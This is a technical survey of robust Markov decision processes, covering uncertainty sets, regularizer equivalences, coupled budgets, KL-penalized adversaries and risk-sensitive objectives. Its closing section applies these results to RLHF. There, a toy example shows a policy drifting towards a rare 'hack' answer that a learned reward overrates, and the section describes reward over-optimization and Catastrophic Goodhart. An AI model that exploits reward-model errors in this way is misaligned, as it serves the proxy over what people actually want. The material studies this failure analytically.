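In most problems, many nominal probabilities are exactly zero, and an adversary that could make a piece jump across a grid would be unrealistically strong. Kumar and colleagues therefore fix these probabilities at zero and compute the spread over the remaining next states. One of their formulas sets the values of impossible next states to zero instead of leaving them out, which would make the L2 spread four times too large in the three-state example. Their explicit formula for the L1 ball correctly leaves them out. In an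 s-rectangular set, every action in a state must have the same impossible next states.

With this change, the penalty can affect decisions even when every radius is the same, because the spread of values over possible next states differs between actions. A spread over all states gives every action the same penalty when the radii are equal, which is why the penalty could not explain the results of Derman and colleagues' experiments. With γ = 0.9 and an L2 radius of 0.1, an action that leads to states with values of 10 or 0 has a penalty of 0.64, and one that leads to values of 5 or 4 has a penalty of 0.06. The agent then avoids actions whose possible next states differ widely in value.

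The same rule gives no protection when the nominal model is deterministic. If every move succeeds in the nominal model, each action has only one possible next state, so the spread is zero. The agent cannot guard against slipping unless the nominal model gives slipping some probability.

A different kind of set avoids negative probabilities altogether. Kumar and colleagues compare their results with a model that Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou proposed in 2021, in which the nominal transition occurs with probability 1 − R and the adversary chooses the next state otherwise. The penalty is then

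γR × (expected next value under the nominal model − lowest value of any state).

The equivalence is exact for every R between 0 and 1, but the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state in the whole problem, even when the real system could never make that jump.

### One budget for all rewards

All these sets let the adversary choose independently in each state. That is often too pessimistic, because errors in a reward function seldom reach their maximum everywhere at once. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) kept the transitions fixed and limited the norm of the whole table of reward changes δ to at most α.

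The derivation is the one-step identity again, with the occupancy measure μ in the place of the action probabilities:

**min over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of Σ μ(s,a)(r₀(s,a) + δ(s,a)) = nominal return − α‖μ‖\*.**

The equality holds for every policy. It is a special case of the duality of Husain and colleagues, with a penalty of zero for reward changes inside the ball and an infinite penalty outside it. With an L2 ball, the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it. With an L1 ball, it applies the entire reduction to the most frequent state-action pair. With an L∞ ball, it lowers every reward by α, so the regularizer is α/(1 − γ) for every policy.

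The penalty is smaller when an agent spreads its visits over states as well as actions. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 might choose once between staying in one state for a reward of 1 per step and going round a loop of four states for 0.95 per step. The table compares an L2 radius of 0.5 in every state with a single L2 radius of 0.5 for all the rewards.

| Plan | Nominal return | Guarantee, separate budgets | Guarantee, one budget |
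|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one state | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Go round the loop | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

An adversary with separate budgets can lower all four rewards in the loop by 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by moving and stays where the nominal reward is highest. An adversary with one budget has to divide it among the rewards, which makes the loop better than staying. Choosing at random at the start, with a 76 per cent chance of taking the loop, raises the guarantee to 7.4. If errors share a budget, an agent using the rectangular model chooses the plan with the lower guarantee.

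The advantage grows with the number of states. For a policy that takes one action in each of n states and visits them equally often, sharing an L2 budget reduces the penalty by a factor of √n. Gadot and colleagues add that a single radius is easier to estimate than a separate radius for each state. They also extend the result to weighted norms, which lets a user allow larger errors in some rewards than in others.

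### Why the Bellman recursion fails

When states share an uncertainty budget, the robust Bellman operator lets the adversary use the full budget in every state. Gadot and colleagues proved that the recursion still converges, but to the value for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original one. In the loop example, the recursion gives 4.5 instead of 7.0.

Value iteration still doesn't work when the worst-case reward for the current policy is known, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits other states, and so changes the penalties there. An action that looks best in one state when the penalties elsewhere are held fixed can therefore lower the overall guaranteed return. The worst-case reward also depends on where the agent starts, since the starting distribution affects the occupancy measure.

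As in an ordinary MDP, a policy that remembers the past never does better than the best stationary one, because some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. If the set of rewards is convex and compact, it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary chooses first.

Gadot and colleagues used these facts to replace value iteration with gradient ascent. Each step has four parts:

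1. Compute how often the current policy visits each state-action pair.
2. Lower the rewards by the worst-case amounts for those frequencies.
3. Compute the ordinary q-values under the lowered rewards.
4. Move the policy a small distance along the ordinary policy gradient for those q-values.

Evaluating a policy takes about as long as in an ordinary MDP. Gadot and colleagues state that for every Lp ball with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the distance from the best guarantee falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Their proof requires a limit on how fast the slope of the penalty can change. This limit exists for p up to 2, but for larger p there is none near policies that never play some action, so the proof does not cover balls with p above 2. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves a slower rate, k^(−1/4), for any compact set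 of rewards, provided the agent can start in any state.

### Tests with changed rewards

In their first experiment, Gadot and colleagues used a small random MDP with known transitions. For a range of radii, they trained one policy against separate L2 budgets and another against a shared one. They then drew 1,000 reward tables from a normal distribution with correlated errors and scored each policy by its average return over the worst 5 per cent of draws. The policies trained against the shared budget scored better and were less sensitive to the choice of radius.

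The scoring rule favours the shared budget almost by definition. If the errors were independent with standard deviation σ, a policy's return would be normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂, and the average of its worst 5 per cent would be the nominal return minus 2.06σ‖μ‖₂. This is the shared-budget objective with α = 2.06σ. Correlated errors change the norm but not the form of the objective. The experiment is best read as showing that a shared budget suits errors spread over the whole reward table.

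For larger problems, they estimated the occupancy measure with a neural network and added the penalty to proximal policy optimization. They tested the method on a continuous version of the Mountaincar task and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with ten random seeds each. The reward penalized entering a certain range of positions, and they changed that range at test time. When the test range differed greatly from the training range, the method did better than both the unmodified algorithm and domain randomization, which trains on many varied reward functions.

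The new method also did better than the unmodified algorithm on the original reward. No policy can do better than an optimal one, so the unmodified algorithm had not found the optimum. Gadot and colleagues cite earlier evidence that regularization can improve average performance. This effect may also explain some of the new method's advantage under changed rewards.

### Transitions with a shared budget

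The same derivation fails for transitions, because each change also alters the occupancy measure, and with it the effect of every other change.

Suppose an agent must pass through two doors in succession, each open with probability 0.9, and an adversary may lower the two probabilities by a total of 0.2. The agent has a 63 per cent chance of getting through if the adversary takes the whole reduction from one door, and a 64 per cent chance if it splits the reduction equally. There are therefore two worst models, one for each door, and their average is less harmful than either. When the rewards are uncertain instead, the average of two worst cases is always another worst case, because the return is linear in the rewards. In the door example the return is a product of the uncertain probabilities, so no support function describes the worst case.

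With many states, the adversary may have to search through a huge number of such combinations. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even when the set is a convex polyhedron. Coupling is still common in practice. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the example of transition probabilities that depend on shared hidden factors.

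Dynamic programming still works with one kind of coupling, the r-rectangular set, because a single model is the worst for every state. Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément introduced these sets in 2018. Each row of transition probabilities is a mixture of r basic distributions with known weights φᵢ(s,a), and the adversary changes the basic distributions independently of one another. A basic distribution might describe what happens in a storm, with φᵢ(s,a) as the chance that an action runs into one. The change that makes the storm worst for one state makes it worst for all, because the weights are never negative.

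If each basic distribution has its own small ball of radius βᵢ, the sum-to-zero argument gives a penalty of γ spread(v) Σ φᵢ(s,a) βᵢ for each action. This is the (s,a)-rectangular penalty with an averaged radius, so a deterministic policy is optimal. The result requires that rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and one basic distribution where rewards depend on the next state and every optimal policy must change over time.

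### A penalty for coupled Lp balls

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a single Lp ball of radius β around the whole table of transition probabilities, the direct counterpart of Gadot and colleagues' set. Changes to the probabilities must again sum to zero for each action, and β must be small enough to keep every probability non-negative.

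Their main idea is to let the adversary choose in two stages. It first divides its budget, assigning an amount b(s,a) to each state-action pair, with ‖b‖ ≤ β. It then faces an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular ball with those radii. The worst case for such a ball was already known to push probability in the same direction k everywhere, lowering the chance of moving from (s,a) to s′ by b(s,a)k(s′). A standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after this kind of change then gives

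**worst-case return = nominal return − max over b and k of γ (k·v)(μ·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b).**

Here v is the nominal value function, and μ·b is the discounted budget that the agent meets along its path. The function v_b is the same quantity as a function of the starting state. The entries of k sum to zero, and its norm is at most 1. The adversary gains by placing its budget where the agent goes often and by steering the agent away from valuable states. It also gains by steering the agent towards states where the adversary has more budget left to use, which makes the denominator smaller.

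Every term in the formula comes from the nominal model, and the equality holds for every policy. But the formula still contains a maximum over b and k, which the rectangular penalties do not. Kumar and colleagues (2025) find the size of the penalty by binary search. The condition printed in their lemma has the inequality reversed, but their algorithm uses the correct one. Each step of the search requires maximizing the length of a matrix times a non-negative vector. For p = 2, they approximate this maximum using eigenvectors, in time proportional to S³A³.

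Any error in the approximation makes the reported guarantee too high, because the approximation considers only some of the ways to divide the budget and can miss the worst one. The paper also shows that the known proof of NP-hardness needs many separate constraints and so does not apply to a single ball, but this does not prove that the problem is easy.

The new method was compared with three others on problems with eight actions, with the same computing time for each method. It found much larger penalties than random sampling of models did. A general-purpose optimizer applied to the formula found slightly larger penalties than the new method on average, though it sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. An allowed adversary can achieve each of these penalties, so the larger ones are closer to the true worst case, which the new method must sometimes have missed.

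### The search for a good policy

Kumar and colleagues (2025) also state that gradient ascent finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁸. They rely on a 2023 theorem by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik, according to which policy gradients reach the best robust policy for any compact uncertainty set.

Kitamura and colleagues showed that the 2023 theorem and a similar one from Kitamura's earlier work are false. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible transition models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking action 1 and 0.505 for always taking action 2. Yet every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other. Gradient descent that starts at the second policy stays close to it.

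No other method can be efficient in general either, unless P = NP. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost is at most 10, but finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard for finite sets of transition models. A computer can still evaluate any given policy quickly.

The refutation removes the proof that gradient ascent succeeds for small Lp balls, but does not show that it fails. Kitamura and colleagues offer a possible replacement. Gradient methods find the best policy if each policy has a unique worst-case transition model, or if a single worst-case model gives the worst q-value for every action. Reward-robust problems meet the uniqueness condition because their transitions are known, and (s,a)- and r-rectangular sets meet the condition on q-values. An adversary can also have a unique best response if it incurs a strongly convex penalty for changing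 transitions. Whether gradient methods find the best policy for s-rectangular sets is an open question, although dynamic programming solves those problems.

Coupled rewards remain tractable only when the transitions are certain. Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the adversary chooses from both a finite, coupled set of reward functions and a finite (s,a)-rectangular set of transition models. The penalty on the occupancy measure therefore cannot simply be added to the penalty on the spread, as the two rectangular penalties are in a twice regularized MDP.

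### Sets and their regularizers

In the table, "small radii" means radii small enough that no change in the set makes a probability negative. The penalties for balls apply to any Lp norm, and those that involve only the current state are given per step.

| Uncertainty set | Regularizer | Exact or bound | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, (s,a)-rectangular intervals | average of α_r over the policy's actions | exact | deterministic |
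| Rewards, s-rectangular ball | α_r‖π‖\* | exact | threshold policy, often random |
| Rewards, one ball for the whole table | α‖μ‖\* over the whole problem | exact | stationary, may be random |
| Transitions, s-rectangular ball without the sum-to-zero condition | γα_P‖v‖\*‖π‖\* | lower bound for valid models | threshold policy, often random |
| Transitions, (s,a)-rectangular ball, changes sum to zero | average of γα_P spread(v) over the policy's actions | exact for small radii, otherwise a lower bound | deterministic |
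| Transitions, s-rectangular ball, changes sum to zero | γα_P spread(v)‖π‖\* | exact for small radii, otherwise a lower bound | threshold policy, often random |
| Transitions, adversary picks the next state with probability R | γR × (expected next value − lowest value) | exact | deterministic |
| Transitions, r-rectangular balls | average of γ spread(v) Σ φᵢβᵢ over the policy's actions | exact for small radii if rewards ignore the next state | deterministic |
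| Transitions, one ball for the whole table | maximum over b and k in the formula above | exact for small radii, but the fast algorithm only approximates it | no simple form known |
| Transitions, general coupled set | no tractable formula known | evaluation is NP-hard | may depend on the history |

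## Penalized transition changes and risk-sensitive objectives, 2012 to 2026

With the uncertainty balls of the previous section, the adversary can choose any transition model inside the ball without penalty. In a soft robust MDP, the adversary may choose any transition model but incurs a penalty for leaving the nominal one, and that penalty is added to the agent's reward. If the penalty is a KL divergence, the worst case has a simple formula that economists and control engineers already used to describe risk aversion.

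### The price of changing a next-state distribution

Let p be the nominal distribution over next states after some action, and v the values of those states. The adversary picks another distribution p̃ and pays (1/β) KL(p̃‖p), so a larger β makes changes cheaper. The result is

**min over p̃ of [E_p̃[v] + (1/β) KL(p̃‖p)] = −(1/β) ln E_p[exp(−βv)].**

To prove this, let Z be the mean of exp(−βv) under p, and let p\*(s′) = p(s′) exp(−βv(s′))/Z. Expanding KL(p̃‖p\*) shows that the bracket equals (1/β) KL(p̃‖p\*) − (1/β) ln Z. The divergence is never negative and is zero only at p̃ = p\*, so p\* is the adversary's best choice. In finance, (1/β) ln E[exp(−βv)] is called the entropic risk. The right side is its negative and can be called the "entropic value".

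Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal odds, so that the mean is 5.

| β | Worst-case chance of 10 | Mean under the worst case | Penalty paid | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 4.75 | 0.12 | 4.88 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 2.69 | 1.11 | 3.80 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For small β, the entropic value is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the lowest value with positive nominal probability. The adversary's choice is always a valid distribution, so the formula does not require a small radius. But the KL divergence is infinite if p̃ allows a transition that p rules out, so the entropic value, like the spread penalty, gives no protection when the nominal model is deterministic. The choice of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a user who doubles every reward must halve β to keep the same policy.

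In the three-state example with p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, letting an adversary change the transitions under a penalty with β = 1 lowers the value of the better action from 3.32 to 2.77. The adversary cuts the chance of reaching G from 0.7 to 0.46.

### From exponential utility to soft robust MDPs

A risk-sensitive MDP assumes that the model is known and scores a policy by more than its average return. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) linked this problem to robustness for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Osogami considered an agent that minimizes the expected exponential of its total cost, a long-established criterion called exponential utility. This is equivalent to minimizing the entropic risk of the total cost.

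Two properties let the agent compute this risk one step at a time. A cost that is already certain simply adds to the risk, and the risk of the total equals the risk of the risk that remains after the next step. Applying the identity at each step gives an adversary who pays a KL price for every transition it changes. (The paper prints the weight on the KL term as the risk parameter itself, but the identity gives its reciprocal.)

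Osogami proved a similar result for hard limits. The conditional tail expectation is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Applying it at every step corresponds to facing an adversary who can multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/α. With α = 0.8, the chance of the bad state in the example rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and the value falls to 3.75. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed that minimizing the same kind of tail average in an MDP also minimizes expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a budget.

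Discounting complicates the link with exponential utility. If Y is the return from the next step on, the entropic value of γY at β equals γ times the entropic value of Y at βγ. The agent's risk aversion therefore shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, and with γ = 0.9 it is close to zero after 50 steps. As a result, the best policy can change over time. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) wrote in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that it was unclear whether exponential utility still has a robust interpretation with discounting. For a deterministic policy, the identity gives such an interpretation if p and p̃ are distributions over whole paths. The rewards are discounted but the KL penalty is not, so the adversary gains little from late changes.

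Zhang and colleagues avoided this drift by applying the same risk measure afresh at each step. With entropic risk, the value of a policy satisfies

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − (γ/β) ln E[exp(−βv(s′))]],

where s′ follows the nominal distribution for (s,a). They proved that this value equals the worst-case discounted sum of r + (γ/β) KL over all transition models. The equality holds for every stationary policy and every state, which is the strongest of the three kinds of equivalence. Some deterministic policy is optimal, and the worst transition model does not change over time.

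The theorem covers every convex risk measure, meaning a convex function that never rises when outcomes improve and falls by exactly m when every outcome improves by m. The adversary's penalty is the measure's convex conjugate. If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the result is an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP.

Two penalties from earlier sections can break these rules. The penalty α_P‖v‖ breaks the rule about m because its ball includes probabilities that do not sum to one. If the radius is large enough to allow negative probabilities, the worst-case value under the spread penalty can fall when outcomes improve.

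### Whose randomness counts as risk?

The classical way to put risk into an MDP is the Markov risk measure, which Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced in 2010. It averages the next-state distributions over the agent's actions and then measures the risk of the mixture. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the risk of each action separately and then average those risks.

Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 10, another always leads to a state worth 0, and the agent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Neither action has an uncertain outcome, so the newer definition gives 5, ignoring discounting. The Markov risk measure treats the coin toss as a risk and gives 3.80 at β = 0.1. In its robust interpretation, the adversary can change the coin's probabilities, so the uncertainty set depends on the policy, unlike that of a standard robust MDP.

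The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. For many risk measures, including entropic risk, they have the same optimal value because some deterministic policy is optimal under both. The optimal values can differ for measures such as the mean semi-deviation, or when the agent has a policy regularizer, because the best policy may then be randomized.

The choice of definition also affects optimization. Earlier work had shown that gradient ascent can stall at a poor policy under the Markov risk measure. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with their definition, gradient ascent comes within ε of the best policy after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², if every policy visits every state under its worst-case model.

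### Learning from recorded data

That gradient is an average over paths generated by the worst-case model, but an agent's data come from the nominal model. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a different method for KL penalties, robust fitted-Z iteration, which learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

The obstacle is the logarithm in the Bellman equation. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the mean of exp(−βv), but not of its logarithm. The method learns the mean itself, which they call Z(s,a), and takes the logarithm afterwards:

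1. Start with Z = 1 for every state-action pair.
2. For each recorded transition to s′, compute exp(−βv(s′)), where v(s′) is the maximum over actions b of r(s′,b) − (γ/β) ln Z(s′,b).
3. Fit a new Z to these numbers by least squares, and repeat from step 2.
4. In each state, choose the action with the largest r(s,a) − (γ/β) ln Z(s,a).

In 2022, Kishan Panaganti and colleagues published a comparable method for hard uncertainty sets, which has to learn a second function for the adversary's constraint. The soft version does not need this function, but its error bound contains the factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, for rewards between 0 and 1. This factor is smallest at β = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, it rises from about 270 at that minimum, β = 0.01, to 220,000 at β = 0.1. The data needed for the same guarantee grows with the square of the factor, so it would increase roughly 650,000 times. Zhang and colleagues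 do not know whether the exponential is an artefact of the proof, though they cite results for similar problems that suggest it is not.

They tested the theory on a ring of 14 states, where the agent moves left, moves right or stays, and sometimes lands one state away from its target. With a 1 per cent chance of missing on each side and β = 0.1, the agent's best policy is to stay at the state with the highest reward, which lies in a risky area. At β = 1 the best policy is to move to a safer area with a lower reward, and when the chance of missing rises to 15 per cent, it is to move to the safest area. When they changed the transitions within a KL ball, these policies performed about as well as policies optimized for a KL ball, and sometimes better when the change was larger than the ball used in training. A larger β reduced the return somewhat under small changes.

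On a ring of 100 states, a neural-network version of the fitted method was more robust than the ordinary optimal policy. Training became less stable as β grew, and the results depended on careful tuning. All these tests changed the probabilities of slips that the nominal model already included, which is the kind of error a KL penalty can account for.

### A price compared with a limit

Users often find it easier to name a limit, such as a KL divergence of at most ε, than a price. Lagrangian duality connects the two:

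**min over KL(p̃‖p) ≤ ε of E_p̃[v] = max over β > 0 of [−(1/β) ln E_p[exp(−βv)] − ε/β].**

The multiplier 1/β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Its optimal value depends on p and v, so it differs between state-action pairs and changes as the algorithm updates its values. For a gamble with outcomes of 10 and 0, a divergence limit of 0.111 corresponds to β = 0.1 and a worst-case expected value of 2.69. With outcomes of 1 and 0, the same limit corresponds to β = 1 and a worst-case expected value of 0.27. If β stays at 0.1, the adversary barely changes the second gamble, and the divergence is only 0.001. Unlike a fixed limit, which allows the same divergence everywhere, a fixed multiplier therefore concentrates protection where the stakes are high.

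For the KL penalty on a policy, penalizing reward changes and limiting them gave the same guarantee, because the adversary's best response had a net penalty of zero. Here the best response has a positive penalty, 1.11 in the example at β = 0.1, and the agent does not actually receive that amount. The soft value can therefore exceed the return under the worst-case model.

Subtracting the adversary's largest possible total penalty from the soft value gives a valid guarantee on the return. If the KL divergence is at most ε at every step, the return is at least the soft value minus γε/(β(1 − γ)). One soft solution thus provides a guarantee for every ε. In the three-state example, only the starting state has uncertain transitions, so the subtraction at β = 1 is 4.74ε. At ε = 0.122, the guarantee is 2.19, which is exactly the worst case. At ε = 0.02, the guarantee is 2.67, below the true worst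 case of 2.87.

The penalized version is also easier to compute for total variation, which is half the L1 distance. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses both a total-variation ball and a total-variation penalty. The ball requires a search for the best cut-off value for each distribution, while a penalty of σ per unit of total variation fixes the cut-off at v_min + σ, where v_min is the lowest value of any state. The worst case is then the nominal mean after every value above the cut-off is reduced to it. For equally likely outcomes of 10 and 0 and σ = 4, the result is 2. Unlike the adversary in the KL version, this one can send the agent to states that the nominal model rules out.

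### Pessimism and optimism in the same formula

The formula for entropic value resembles the smoothed maximum in maximum-entropy RL, but with the opposite sign. If two actions have q-values of 10 and 0, and the agent pays a KL price for leaving a uniform reference policy, the soft value at β = 0.1 is

(1/β) ln [½ exp(10β) + ½ exp(0)] = 6.20.

With the same numbers, the entropic value for uncertain next states was 3.80. It is below the mean of 5 because an adversary chooses the next-state probabilities, whereas the soft value is above the mean because the agent chooses the action probabilities.

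Deriving maximum-entropy RL as probabilistic inference can lead readers to confuse the two signs. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, is a standard reference for this approach. Each step either succeeds or fails, with a probability of success proportional to exp(βr), and the goal is to infer which paths are likely given that every step succeeded. The probability of each path is then proportional to its nominal probability times the exponential of β times its total reward.

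This conditioning changes the probabilities of the next states as well as those of the actions. The inferred probability of moving to s′ is proportional to p(s′) exp(βv(s′)), so good outcomes look more likely than they are, and risky actions can look better than they are. Holding the transitions at their nominal probabilities and inferring only the actions removes this optimism. The average over next states is then an ordinary mean, and the result is maximum-entropy RL.

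*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, July 2026) puts all these cases into one Bellman equation. The equation applies (1/β) ln E[exp(β·)] twice, with one β for actions and another for next states. This expression gives the mean as β approaches zero, the maximum as β approaches plus infinity, and the minimum as β approaches minus infinity. The table applies the equation to a choice between a guaranteed value of 4 and a gamble on 10 or 0, with a uniform reference policy.

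| Problem | Parameter for actions | Parameter for next states | Value of the gamble | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | +∞ | 0 | 5.00 | 100% |
| Risk-averse, or soft robust | +∞ | −1 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Worst possible next state | +∞ | −∞ | 0.00 | 0% |
| Maximum-entropy RL | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 73% |
| Inference over actions and next states | 1 | 1 | 9.31 | 99.5% |
| KL penalties on policy and transitions | 1 | −1 | 0.69 | 3.5% |

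Maximum-entropy RL is neutral towards uncertain transitions, so its random policy offers no protection in this example. The agent gambles less often than it would under ordinary RL, but only because it randomizes.

Rosas and colleagues also explain why exponentials recur. A Bellman equation requires an average that can be computed one step at a time and that changes by exactly the amount of any known reward added to the returns. One family of averages applies a utility function to the returns, takes the mean, and then inverts the function. When rewards are additive, the only members of this family that meet both requirements are the ordinary mean and the averages with exponential utility.

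Their three dualities rewrite a problem without changing which policy is best. The first exchanges probabilities with returns. The second exchanges the way of averaging for a change to the returns, which connects regularization with robustness. The third exchanges the way of averaging for a change to the probabilities, as when a tail expectation becomes an ordinary mean over the worst outcomes. They note that each duality was already known and that their contribution is to derive all three from a single construction.

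They list the general robust Bellman equation as the case with parameters of plus and minus infinity. That limit gives only one robust problem, in which the adversary may choose any next state with positive nominal probability. A KL ball of limited radius doesn't correspond to a single parameter value, because its multiplier varies with the state and the values.

### Penalizing the policy and the transitions together

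Gu and colleagues combine both kinds of regularization. The agent is penalized for deviating from a reference policy by a KL term with coefficient 1/η, and the adversary changes the transitions either within a total-variation ball or subject to a total-variation penalty. The transitions are mixtures of basic distributions, as in the r-rectangular sets of the previous section. Bellman equations hold in both versions, and the optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(ηQ), where Q is the robust q-value. This policy is usually random, although a deterministic policy would be optimal without the policy penalty.

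The practical reasons given for the policy penalty are that it lets training start from an existing policy, keeps the agent close to a safe baseline, and avoids an exact search for the best action when there are very many actions. The earlier results on KL penalties add a further reason, since they show that the combined objective is the exact worst case when an adversary changes both the transitions and, within the KL set, the rewards. The objective remains tractable because the reward changes are independent across states.

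Their algorithm learns by interacting with the nominal environment and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. With d basic distributions, H steps per episode and K episodes, its average shortfall from the best policy is at most of order d²H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the bound for an earlier robust method that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The bound assumes that every policy explores enough and that there is a failure state with no reward and no exit.

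One experiment used five states, 16 actions and three steps. The best first action in training was the opposite of the best one at test time. The algorithm was more robust than three methods that ignore uncertain transitions, and it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the earlier robust method. Most of the robustness in this test probably came from the treatment of transitions, because two of the three non-robust methods also optimize a random policy and the earlier robust method has no policy penalty.

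### What a penalized adversary does for optimization

A strongly convex penalty can leave the adversary with a single best response, and Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient methods succeed when the best response is unique. This helps little for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where gradient methods already succeed without a penalty.

A penalty could help more with coupled sets, but it must be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the return. In the earlier example of two doors, the adversary did best by taking its whole reduction of 0.2 from one door. Suppose the penalty is τ times the sum of the squared reductions. If τ is below 0.5, there are still two worst models, one for each door, but if τ is above 0.5, the only worst model splits the reduction equally. The adversary's problem is then convex, so standard methods can solve it. In larger problems, a penalty this strong may limit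 the adversary to small changes. The hardness results for coupled sets still apply to the problem without a penalty.

Kitamura and colleagues also give a KL example in which the adversary's penalty for changing an action's transitions does not depend on how often the agent takes that action. In the soft robust MDP of Zhang and colleagues, the penalty applies only when the agent takes the action. This difference affects whether the agent should randomize. Suppose two actions each yield 10 or 0 with equal odds, the penalty is 10 per unit of KL divergence, and there is no discounting. Always taking the same action guarantees 3.80 under either rule. Choosing between the two with equal probability guarantees 3.80 if the penalty applies only to actions taken, but 4.38 if it applies in full to both, because each change then affects only half of the agent's choices.

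## What the equivalence guarantees for learned rewards, 2024 to 2026

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a learned model that is known to be imperfect. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward. The language model then trains on that reward, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. The current version of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026.

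The reward-robust theorems are well suited to language models trained on learned rewards. Adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text, so only the reward is uncertain. One can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Brekelmans and colleagues named learning from human preferences as an application of their analysis. Users need to know which errors in the reward model the penalty protects against.

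### The size of error covered

Let Δr be the reward model's score for an output minus its true reward, and let 1/β again be the strength of the penalty. (Many papers on language models use β for the strength itself.) The KL robust set described earlier contains the errors for which the average of exp(βΔr) under the reference policy is at most 1. For an output with reference probability p, this implies the limit

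**Δr ≤ (1/β) ln(1/p).**

With β = 10, the reward for an output with a probability of one in a million may be too high by at most 1.38. For an output with a probability of one in a trillion, the limit is only 2.76.

The same limit applies to a group of outputs that share a flaw, with p as their total probability. The group usually matters more than any single long answer, which is extremely improbable. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the limit for that answer is 13.9. If one in a million of the model's answers shares a flaw, the limit for that group is 1.38.

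The KL set requires the reward model to underrate other outputs as well as keep its error below the limit. If the model scores everything else correctly, only the weaker guarantee for errors outside the set applies, which subtracts (1/β) times the logarithm of the average. For the one-in-a-million flaw, this lowers the guarantee by 0.07 for an error of 1.38, 0.62 for an error of 2, and 1.62 for an error of 3. Beyond the limit, each additional unit of error lowers the guarantee by about one unit.

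### How over-optimization begins

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious score that favours the rare third answer, the "hack". In the version shown in the table, the spurious score is 1 for the hack and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The hack's reward is therefore 0.24 above its true acceptability.

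| β | Chance of the hack | Average learned reward | Average acceptability | Regularized value | Largest error covered for the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.45 | no limit |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while acceptability first improves and then falls below that of the reference policy. This pattern is called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in language models in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

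When β exceeds 16, the error falls outside the KL set and the guarantee no longer applies. The policy can still do well without the guarantee, and at β = 20 it is still better than the reference. At β = 50, the regularized value is 0.56 but the true average is only 0.47, so the regularized value is not a lower bound on performance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL condition averages an exponential, so it depends mainly on how often the reference policy produces outputs with very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(βΔr) is then infinite for every positive β, so no penalty strength brings the error into the set.

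The guarantee is lost if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They construct these policies by raising the probability of outputs with rewards above a threshold t to about 1/t, then letting t grow.

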